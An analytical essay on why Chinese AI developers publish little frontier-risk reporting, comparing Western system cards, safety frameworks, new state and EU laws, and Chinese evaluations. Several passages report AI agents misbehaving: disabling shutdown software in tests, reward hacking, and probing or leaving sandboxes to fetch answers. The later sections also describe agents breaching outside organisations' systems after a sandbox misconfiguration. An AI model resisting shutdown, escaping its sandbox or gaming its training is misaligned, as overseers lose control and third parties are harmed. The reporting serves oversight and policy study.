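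Neither law has had a visible effect on Chinese reporting of the most serious risks. The gaps that SemiAnalysis found remained in mid-September 2026, more than a year after the European duties began. Companies may have sent documents to European officials privately, since the Act does not require them to publish everything they submit. CAICT's January 2026 report discusses the European code and the Californian law, but only in a survey of regulation abroad. It offers Chinese exporters no advice on complying with either.

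Europe's leverage also varies by company. Officials can fine a developer that sells a service to European businesses and wants to keep doing so. They will find it harder to put pressure on a start-up that has no European office and releases its model weights for free, because European users can download the model from a website run by someone else.

### When criticism has a cost

Western critics have loudly criticized DeepSeek since it released R1, but it still released V3.2 without safety results. Critics can embarrass the company abroad, but most of its users want a cheap and capable model, and bad press does not stop them from getting one.

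Governments can harm a developer more than newspapers can, but their threats do not necessarily encourage openness. In December 2025 Florida's governor proposed to bar state agencies from using DeepSeek. A developer could lose customers because of such a ban, just as it could lose computing power because of tighter export controls. But DeepSeek has no assurance that publishing a good system card would lift a ban or get it more chips. If it expects the same treatment whether or not it publishes one, the threat gives it no reason to do so.

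The United States has also weakened some of the contacts that might allow friendlier pressure. In March 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's AI safety association, on the Entity List. Elmgren and colleagues note that the listing does not forbid non-commercial exchanges, but they expect its unclear boundaries to discourage them. Chinese safety researchers who can't easily work with foreign colleagues have fewer chances to learn their standards for testing models and introduce them in China.

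Pressure is more likely to work when a company can get something it wants by publishing. *Nature* could offer DeepSeek scientific recognition in return. A foreign bank could refuse to buy a model without public test results, and a cloud provider could refuse to host one without a system card. But neither has an obvious reason to insist on public results if the developer will share them under a confidentiality agreement.

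The argument explains less well why some companies act before anyone forces them to. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and warned about the model's hacking ability, though no outsider is known to have required either step. Inferential Gap finds that American AI leaders have strongly influenced the thinking of the company's co-founder, Tang Jie, whose July 2026 letter borrowed research ideas from Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai seems to have learned from the example of foreign rivals that had no power over it.

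## How recent and how secure Western reporting is

The example that Z.ai learned from is only a few years old. OpenAI published its first system card for a language model in 2023, and leading American developers have since released important models with a late card or none. American reporting may be the habit of a few companies that most other developers, including Western ones, never adopted, although people who ask why Chinese developers are silent usually treat it as normal. If it is only the habit of a few companies, much of the silence needs no specifically Chinese explanation.

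### From model cards to safety frameworks

Model cards began as a proposal about fairness. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, suggested that developers attach a short document to each trained model, stating what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups, such as men and women. The paper's worked examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity, and it did not cover weapons or loss of control.

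OpenAI published a system card for DALL·E 2, an image generator, in April 2022 and one for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card was much closer to a modern risk report. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model for OpenAI, and a team that later became METR had checked whether it could copy itself and acquire resources.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, Britain encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted that November. OpenAI released its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the month of the Seoul commitments.

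Most companies that have a framework adopted it later still. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 such companies in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The older frameworks also kept changing. The versions that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were using in late 2025 all dated from between April and September of that year, according to a table by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

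When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, fewer than half of those 12 companies had a framework, and a Chinese manager could reasonably have seen the practice as an experiment by a few foreign rivals. That excuse is weaker for the models of 2026. GPT-4's system card was three and a half years old by the time the SemiAnalysis review ended in September, so other developers had had plenty of time to copy its format.

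### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published a first safety document about three weeks later, in mid-April. On 14 April OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card.

xAI was slower than Google. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, calling it the most intelligent model in the world, and published a model card on 20 August. The delay of 42 days happens to equal the median that SemiAnalysis found for Chinese safety results that came out after launch.

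Any developer could skip the report, as Google and OpenAI have, by calling a model experimental or saying that it falls short of the frontier. DeepSeek could have done so for V3.2, which trailed the best American models. These are also poor excuses, because calling a model an experiment doesn't make it safer when millions of people can use it.

A late report does less damage for these models than for open-weight ones, because the companies could still have withdrawn them. The American lapses also drew complaints within days or weeks, because people had come to expect a report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4.

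Three well-known cases show that not every leading American model is released with a full account of its dangers, but they don't show how often American companies fail to report.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Frameworks have a different weakness, because a company can publish one that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

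Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation is a harsh standard for an industry this young. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practices found anywhere among the twelve. The typical framework therefore falls far short even of what other AI companies have already written down.

Vague wording accounts for many of the low marks. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", without making clear who would make the final decision. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Readers of such a framework can't predict what the company will do when a test goes badly, or check afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warned that this could let them all lower their standards together.

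Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies had made theirs depend on what competitors did.

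Anthropic still publishes, and version 3.0 provides for regular risk reports, so the company weakened its promise to act more than its promise to inform. But Chinese developers who doubt the value of Western frameworks have a fair point, because a company can rewrite its framework when it becomes inconvenient. The company with the best score in the SaferAI study did so within months.

### Three leaders and everyone else

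If risk reporting is the habit of only a few Western companies, other Western developers should report about as little as Chinese ones do. The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index helps test this because it added Mistral, the leading French developer, to the eight companies graded in December 2025.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
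|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | D- |

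One American, one Chinese and one European company failed overall, and the European one, Mistral, came last. The Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global rather than a regional problem. The scores support this, as the largest gap between companies ranked next to each other, 0.69 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, is between Google DeepMind and Meta. On information sharing, xAI got the same D as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

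All five American companies, however, did better than all three Chinese ones on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests. The American companies also did better on safety frameworks. These two categories are the closest to public risk reporting. xAI ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall partly because it failed on current harms, where both Chinese companies got a C-minus. xAI's reporting on dangerous capabilities was poor, with no results on whether its models could automate AI research, but the panel still ranked that reporting above any it had seen from China.

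Mistral is the best evidence that the causes are not all specific to China. It has no Chinese regulator to satisfy and no reason to fear the Communist Party, yet it received an F for both risk assessment and frameworks, as DeepSeek did. Like the Chinese start-ups, Mistral is much smaller than the American leaders, trails them in capability and releases many open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute also noted that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk. A company with those characteristics might publish little wherever it was based.

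One French company can't establish that, and its case is weak evidence about Alibaba, which is large and wealthy. The index also has the same weakness as the earlier edition. Its seven reviewers graded mostly public material, plus survey answers from five companies, so they could give little credit for private tests. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3.

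### What the law requires companies to publish

American reporting was voluntary when Google, OpenAI and xAI fell short in 2025. California changed that with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature acted partly because reporting was uneven. It found, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

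The main duties apply to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside involvement. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, an AI acting without human oversight or a loss of control. A system card containing this information is enough, so the legislature in effect made the leading companies' existing practice mandatory.

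Other authorities have followed with laws of their own, and the main differences lie in what the public gets to see.

| Law | In force | Published | Sent to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; summary of catastrophic-risk tests and results at release | Safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use |
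| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted report of a yearly independent audit | Safety incidents within 72 hours; the audit report |
| European Union, AI Act | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models, enforced from 2 August 2026 | Summary of the content used in training | Technical documentation; for the most advanced models, safety frameworks and risk reports |

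New York copied California's revenue and computing thresholds. Its law (New York State Senate, 2026) also requires large developers to register and lets officials consider further publication rules. Illinois will go furthest, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, because an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied.

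The European Union relies much more on confidential reports. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, but gives its technical documentation to authorities or to companies that build on the model. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks from weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, those that sign the code of practice send their safety framework and risk reports to the EU's AI Office, which must keep confidential information secret. They publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk.

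European reports go mainly to officials, so their readership is closer to that of Chinese filings than of American system cards. An official may learn a great deal about a model's ability to help with a biological attack while the model's users learn little. But the European rules cover the dangers that Chinese filing leaves out.

### How secure the new duties are

SB 53 would probably have required a company of xAI's size to publish its results for Grok 4 by the day of release. It is less certain that the law would have covered GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not said how much computing power it used to train the model. Calling a model "experimental" would not have exempted Google if the model had met the law's threshold, because the law makes an exception only when outsiders get a model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

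The state laws leave companies a lot of freedom. Developers choose their own tests, so a developer with a vague framework has less to report. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if they describe what they removed and why. Anthropic could also have dropped its pause pledge legally under SB 53 if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The fines are small as well. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold and a far smaller share for the leading companies. New York originally planned penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but lawmakers cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

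Federal opposition is a bigger threat. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026, when Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) described the choices the state faced, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

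A legal duty to publish does not guarantee publication either. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 of the companies the office contacted had not yet published a summary of their training content. This summary is the simplest public document that European law requires, though some companies may still have had time to publish it, because the Act gives models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027.

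### American accounts of escaped agents

The new laws keep most incident reports from the public. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests. They will release only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Yet in the summer of 2026 the public learned a good deal about American AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems.

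In August OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR's separate investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) recounts. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access.

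The law probably did not require the companies to publish. Under California's SB 53, a reportable incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. It is doubtful that Anthropic's breaches qualified, and a report on them would have gone confidentially to a state office. Ziosi argues that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

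These accounts are good evidence that American companies publish embarrassing facts, though the companies had less choice than it may seem. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face spoke before OpenAI did, and that Anthropic's announcement came only days after OpenAI's. Anthropic must have known that the organisations its models had breached could disclose the breaches themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission had questioned both companies about safety incidents even after they published.

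DeepSeek has also described misbehaving agents, but only in its technical papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic published separate accounts of their incidents. A Chinese executive who read those accounts would have learned how to write one and how much unwelcome attention publishing one attracts.

### Holding Chinese companies to the same standard

California's lawmakers deliberately spared smaller companies behind the frontier from SB 53's stricter requirements. Even if MiniMax moved to San Francisco, the law would not require it to publish results on biological or cyber risk, because its revenue is too low. At most, it would have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses, and only if it had used enough computing power in training. By this standard, it is not odd for a loss-making start-up to publish little, and critics who compare MiniMax with Anthropic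 expect more of it than American law would require.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are too large to use the same defence. A fairer comparison for them is with Meta and xAI, wealthy American companies that entered the field after OpenAI and report less than the leaders. Both have published a framework, and both scored higher than Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment.

The newness of the practice doesn't explain the difference either, because every company had to start from nothing. Cohere and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Cohere's was the weakest of the twelve that SaferAI examined, but it shows that a company can produce one without OpenAI's money or safety staff. Alibaba, which has far more resources than Cohere, had published none by June 2026.

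The late start could still matter if Chinese companies are following Western ones two or three years behind. Western frameworks spread from one company to at least twelve between September 2023 and November 2025, mostly before any law required them. If Chinese developers are simply late, their reporting should spread at a similar rate over the next few years, even if the CAC never asks for it.

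## Whether the tests are done in private or not done

A late start can explain why a company has published no risk report, but not whether it has any test results to report. The other explanations differ on this point. If Chinese developers report only to regulators, or keep quiet to protect their business, the results exist and the companies are withholding them from the public. If managers don't think the work is worth paying for, the companies never ran many of the tests. Weak outside pressure fits either case, because a company that nobody pushes may keep its results private or never produce any.

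Whether developers test in private depends on the kind of test. Companies that have been through filing should have results from content and refusal tests, but filing doesn't produce any on dangerous capabilities. Zhang Linghan directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang, Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models, meaning deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and instead rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Officials may therefore hear about a dangerous model, but only if its developer tested for the danger.

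The China Media Project is confident that all Chinese AI companies have internal safety benchmarks. That is probably true, but a test for forbidden political answers would count as a safety benchmark.

### What DeepSeek has tested

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao, who summarised the story for the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, described these as risks to public safety and social stability. They wrote that the evaluation's scope and timing were unavailable and that DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Quietly Tests Safeguards Against AI Self-Replication* instead reports that the evaluation focused on self-replication and cyber attacks, but gives no findings, dates or model names.

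These descriptions suggest different tests. A check on "social stability" could consist largely of content tests, while self-replication is a loss-of-control risk. The two accounts may still describe parts of the same evaluation. They are probably based on the same original report, so the second does little to confirm the first.

DeepSeek had a reason to run such tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory found no model that crossed a red line in its July 2025 tests, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), but Chang and Hsiao note that the laboratory's research raised concerns about self-replication in recent versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek may have wanted to check that finding, although nobody has established that its evaluation came after that research.

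DeepSeek states in its public disclosure document that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but this would be true even if it had run only the tests needed for filing. The *Nature* paper is firmer evidence, since it shows that DeepSeek had safety results for R1 by September 2025. It doesn't show that the company had them in January, when it released the weights.

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported that on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on four risks: cyber attacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company promised to test every model it intends to release as open weights for all four risks, without the safeguards that protect the version on its own servers. It will then compare the model with leading open-weight and closed models. If the model matches the frontier in any of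 the four areas, DeepSeek will release the weights only after finding a sufficient safety margin and recording it internally.

A company that follows this policy will have results from dangerous-capability tests, but Liu mentions no promise to publish them, so outsiders may never see them. The policy covers future releases, so it is weak evidence about how DeepSeek tested V3.2 or V4. Liu also cautions that companies may not keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

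Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a model released in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in tests involving blackmail and explicit permission to shut it down.

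Improvement in such specific behaviours is some evidence that DeepSeek had been measuring them, but better training in following instructions could have had the same effect. Fangcun had only public access to the model and could not see what DeepSeek had tested. Open-weight models do give outsiders more opportunity for scrutiny, as Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, but downloading a model doesn't give them access to its developer's files.

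### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

Z.ai has made the most detailed claims of private testing. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether they had tested their latest frontier model after fine-tuning it (giving it a short round of extra training) for dangerous tasks, such as designing biological agents. The table gives the answers to this and three related questions.

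| Question | Z.ai | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests after fine-tuning for dangerous tasks | Yes, in at least three high-risk areas | None | None |
| Written policy on telling outside authorities that a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk | Must notify a regulator | No policy | No policy |
| Safety framework | Published, partly implemented | Published, partly implemented | Published, partly implemented |
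| Technical safety staff | Confidential | Four people | Several teams, no number given |

Z.ai claimed to have run a kind of test that OpenAI said it had not run. OpenAI said it had tested versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, which it considered appropriate for models whose weights it doesn't release. Z.ai does release weights, so it had more reason to test what retraining could do.

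If Z.ai's answer was accurate, the company has had results on biological, chemical and cyber risks since 2025. But the other areas it listed were persuasion and "political", which suggests it was thinking partly of content security. Z.ai also didn't explain what the biological test involved. Testers might have measured whether the model could guide someone through growing a pathogen, or only whether it still refused to.

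Z.ai also told the Future of Life Institute that it had published a safety framework, which may be why a table from November 2025 credited the company with one that other observers could not find. In its summer 2026 index, the institute stated that Z.ai had no published framework. Because Z.ai got a public fact wrong, its claims about private testing are harder to believe. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

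Z.ai's answer about regulators is the best direct support for the idea that Chinese companies report dangers privately. The company said its policy required it to notify the authorities promptly, even about a model it did not release. It also claimed to have a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours about particular risks, such as biological or cyber ones. Chinese officials may therefore know more about Z.ai's models than the public does. But the duty applies only when a model exceeds the company's limit, and Z.ai did not say whether any model had.

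Z.ai answered the institute's survey again in 2026, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute recorded that the released version of Z.ai's GLM-5 was the version that went through the final round of safety evaluations. That implies there was a final round, but the institute found no details of any biological or chemical tests in it.

Alibaba may have results even though it did not answer. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, Alibaba and Tencent have both released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. A developer can hardly know it has reduced an ability without measuring it before and after. If the report is right, both companies probably have cyber results they could publish.

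### CAICT's ratings of coding models

Some results on Chinese models come from the state-affiliated institute CAICT. In July 2025 it rated 15 open-source models that write computer code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI gives the distribution:

| Risk level | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

CAICT published the full results that November. According to AI Safety in China, the tests covered malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. Describing an attack in ordinary language gave non-experts working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

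These tests resemble the cyber section of a system card much more than the tests for filing do, but they still mix what a model can do with what it will do when asked. CAICT itself observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values.

CAICT also anonymised most of its results, so a business choosing a Qwen model usually can't look up how that model scored. It was already doing this in late 2024, when it tested nine multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and seven language models against various attacks. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* notes that CAICT did not publicly attribute the scores to companies. It has made exceptions, such as a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, where it named DeepSeek's R1 and reported that 6% of the model's reasoning processes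 touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new kind of content security risk.

It is unclear whether the developers receive the scores that CAICT doesn't publish. CAICT could download open-source models and test them without the developers' help. But it also works with China's AI Industry Alliance to recruit companies for its benchmark, and a company that agreed to take part would expect to see its own results.

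The arrangements for 2026 make private feedback more likely. CAICT invited companies to register their models, planned to test them in June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests include safety tests of coding models and automated safety checks on agents. A company that earns a certificate learns at least that its model passed, and a company whose model fails will want to know why.

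If CAICT does share full scores, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai may each have unpublished evidence about cyber misuse. Because CAICT did the testing, they could have obtained this evidence without hiring safety researchers or investing much in safety.

### What missing documents can prove

The case that companies don't run the tests relies heavily on the fact that nobody can find documents describing them. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists only "Not Mentioned" for biological, chemical and cyber tests of DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. The institute wrote that both companies offered little or nothing substantive to assess, but acknowledged that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. SemiAnalysis made the same point about its own count.

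When few developers publish their test results, a developer's silence is weak evidence that it ran no tests. Suppose that 100 of 200 developers test for dangerous capabilities, but only five of those publish the results. Of the 195 silent developers, 95 have run tests, so someone who concludes that a silent developer did no testing will be wrong nearly half the time.

A company's silence about a test is more informative when the company would normally want to publish the result. Cyber results, for example, can help sell a coding model. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software, but did not explain what the score meant for safety. The Future of Life Institute did not count this as risk assessment because Z.ai had not presented it as such. Yet the benchmark can reveal danger, and Anthropic used it in the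 cyber section of its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

Biological and chemical tests don't double as advertising, because no company promotes its model as good at helping people make a nerve agent. The lack of published results in these areas is therefore more likely to mean that the tests weren't done, though Z.ai may be an exception, given its survey answer.

Official priorities are consistent with this. In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control over highly advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China* described it as surprising that the report did not discuss biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. Companies that look to CAICT for guidance had more encouragement to test for malware than for help with pathogens.

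### Evidence that could settle the question

The CAC could settle much of this by publishing a yearly summary of what developers send it, without naming companies or revealing scores. If it reported that eight developers had submitted biological tests, critics could no longer argue that nobody runs them. If it had received none, private reporting to the CAC could not be the reason the public sees none, though companies might still have kept some results to themselves.

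An independent auditor could do the same for a single company by confirming which tests it ran on a named model, and when. DeepSeek's new policy should make this easier by creating dated records for an auditor to check, since its ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model that equals or surpasses the strongest open-weight models in one of the four risk areas. The auditor would also have to judge the quality of the tests, because a company could say it had tested a model after asking it only a few multiple-choice questions about biology.

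Employees could describe what their companies tested and who saw the results. One anonymous account, like the one in the 2025 story about DeepSeek, can establish little, but matching accounts from several people, with dates and model names, would be hard to dismiss. Employees could also reveal that a company ran no tests, which is otherwise very difficult to prove.

Companies could publish old test results once they are less sensitive. The dates of the tests would matter as much as the scores. If DeepSeek published results from biological tests of V4 that it had completed before the launch, that would prove it had withheld them. Tests completed months after the launch would suggest that it had released the weights without knowing the risk. To prevent doubts about backdating, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its unpublished report on the day it releases a model. The fingerprint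 is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone edits the text. When the company later published the report, anyone could check that it was the same document.

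## Why some developers in China publish more than others

Until such records exist, the best way to test the explanations is to compare Chinese organisations with one another. They share a national regulator, so differences in how much they publish probably have another cause. Each explanation implies a different pattern of who publishes and when.

| Explanation | Who should publish more | When reporting should increase |
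|---|---|---|
| Rules aimed at content, with private reporting | Organisations that don't depend on filing, with little difference among companies | When the CAC asks for public results |
| Little investment in safety | Developers with more safety staff, or with leaders who take catastrophe seriously | After a developer hires specialists or sets money aside |
| Fear of unwelcome attention | Organisations with little to lose from officials, investors or foreign bans | When silence becomes riskier than disclosure |
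| Weak outside pressure | Companies that need the approval of foreign customers, partners or journals | When someone with leverage asks |
| A late start | Companies closest to the American leaders | Gradually, two or three years after the Americans |

The first three rows all predict that a state-backed laboratory that doesn't live from selling models will publish more than a company does.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

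The Shanghai AI Laboratory fits that description, and it has published more about dangerous capabilities than the companies have. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports its July 2025 tests of 18 models, which follow the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Testers consider where people will use a model, who or what could cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible.

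The laboratory then sets two limits for each kind of risk. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, so its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the model's safeguards and control its use. In the red zone, the developer should stop development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

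The tests cover seven areas. For cyber risk, the models had to break into servers to find hidden text, and to turn a software flaw into a working attack without help. For biological risk, they had to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, a skill that could help someone whose experiments keep failing. Questions about hazardous biology and chemistry measured what the models knew and whether they refused to answer. In the self-replication test, an agent had to copy its weights, code and software environment to another machine and get the copy running.

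| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
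| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

The laboratory also found that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in cyber attacks, persuasion and collusion.

Chinese institutions evidently have people who can design such tests, and the authorities do not forbid them to publish dangerous-capability results that cover well-known Chinese models. Neither a lack of expertise nor a ban therefore explains the silence. The evidence against a ban would be stronger if the results had been alarming, but no model crossed a red line. The laboratory's publications therefore do not show what happens when a Chinese institution announces that a popular domestic model could help someone build a weapon.

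The tests reveal much less about the companies than about the models. Eight of the 18 models were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. All eight were open-weight, so neither company had to take part. The laboratory tested nothing from Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, Tencent or ByteDance. Alibaba may have run similar tests before releasing its models, or it may have learned the results from the laboratory's report.

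The laboratory's incentives also differ from a company's. Its researchers build their careers on published work, and the laboratory loses no customers when one of Alibaba's Qwen models does badly. This difference fits the argument that companies publish little because they fear attention. It fits equally well with the explanation that companies invest little in studying these risks, which is part of the laboratory's job but would distract Alibaba from its business.

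In February 2026 the laboratory published an updated edition with harder cyber scenarios and new tests of agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. The laboratory also proposed and tested ways to reduce the risks. The update covers five areas but not biological and chemical risks, on which the laboratory had been least able to reassure readers in July.

In the same month, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presented a second framework for evaluating frontier risks. Tong, Zhao and their colleagues, who include Zeng Yi, work at institutions such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. None of them lists an affiliation with a leading model developer. Research institutes in two cities have therefore taken up work that companies rarely publish, so the difference between institutes and companies seems to reflect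 more than one laboratory's preference.

### Foreign revenue and openness about agents

MiniMax and Z.ai make a better comparison, since both are loss-making start-ups that release open weights and have shareholders in Hong Kong. But MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad and Z.ai only 9.8%. If foreign audiences push Chinese companies to disclose more, MiniMax should disclose more than Z.ai.

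Colville looked at what Chinese developers disclose about agents that misbehave in training and testing. He considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming and MiniMax the least.

Most of the disclosures concern reward hacking. In a well-known early example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and used points to measure its progress. The agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets, which scored more points than finishing the race. Today's agents write code and use the internet, so they have many more ways to cheat. For example, an agent that has to fix a program may look for somebody else's solution online.

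DeepSeek, Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi have all reported agents that did something like this. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are meant to limit what a model can reach, and used whatever network access they had to look for answers outside. Moonshot wrote that its Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems early on because more capable agents explore more aggressively. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team argued that developers can't simply patch reward hacking, since long training towards an imperfect goal inevitably produces it.

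In September, another group at Alibaba compared the company's Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. The researchers admitted that Qwen3.8 tried to leave its sandbox to find answers, but they found that a competitor's model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was the most inclined to try. They did not measure how often the attempts succeeded.

These admissions are milder than the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published in the summer of 2026. None of the Chinese papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or damaged another organisation's systems, and Colville knows of no outside tester who has found such a case.

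MiniMax has been candid about some reward hacking in its M2 and M3 models. Its posts describe the problem in mathematical proofs and in chatbots designed to seem realistic, but they don't mention whether agents tried to leave their sandboxes. Perhaps none did, or MiniMax never checked. Moonshot's silence on this is harder to excuse, because its Kimi K3 model went straight to GitHub when Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested it in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to some websites.

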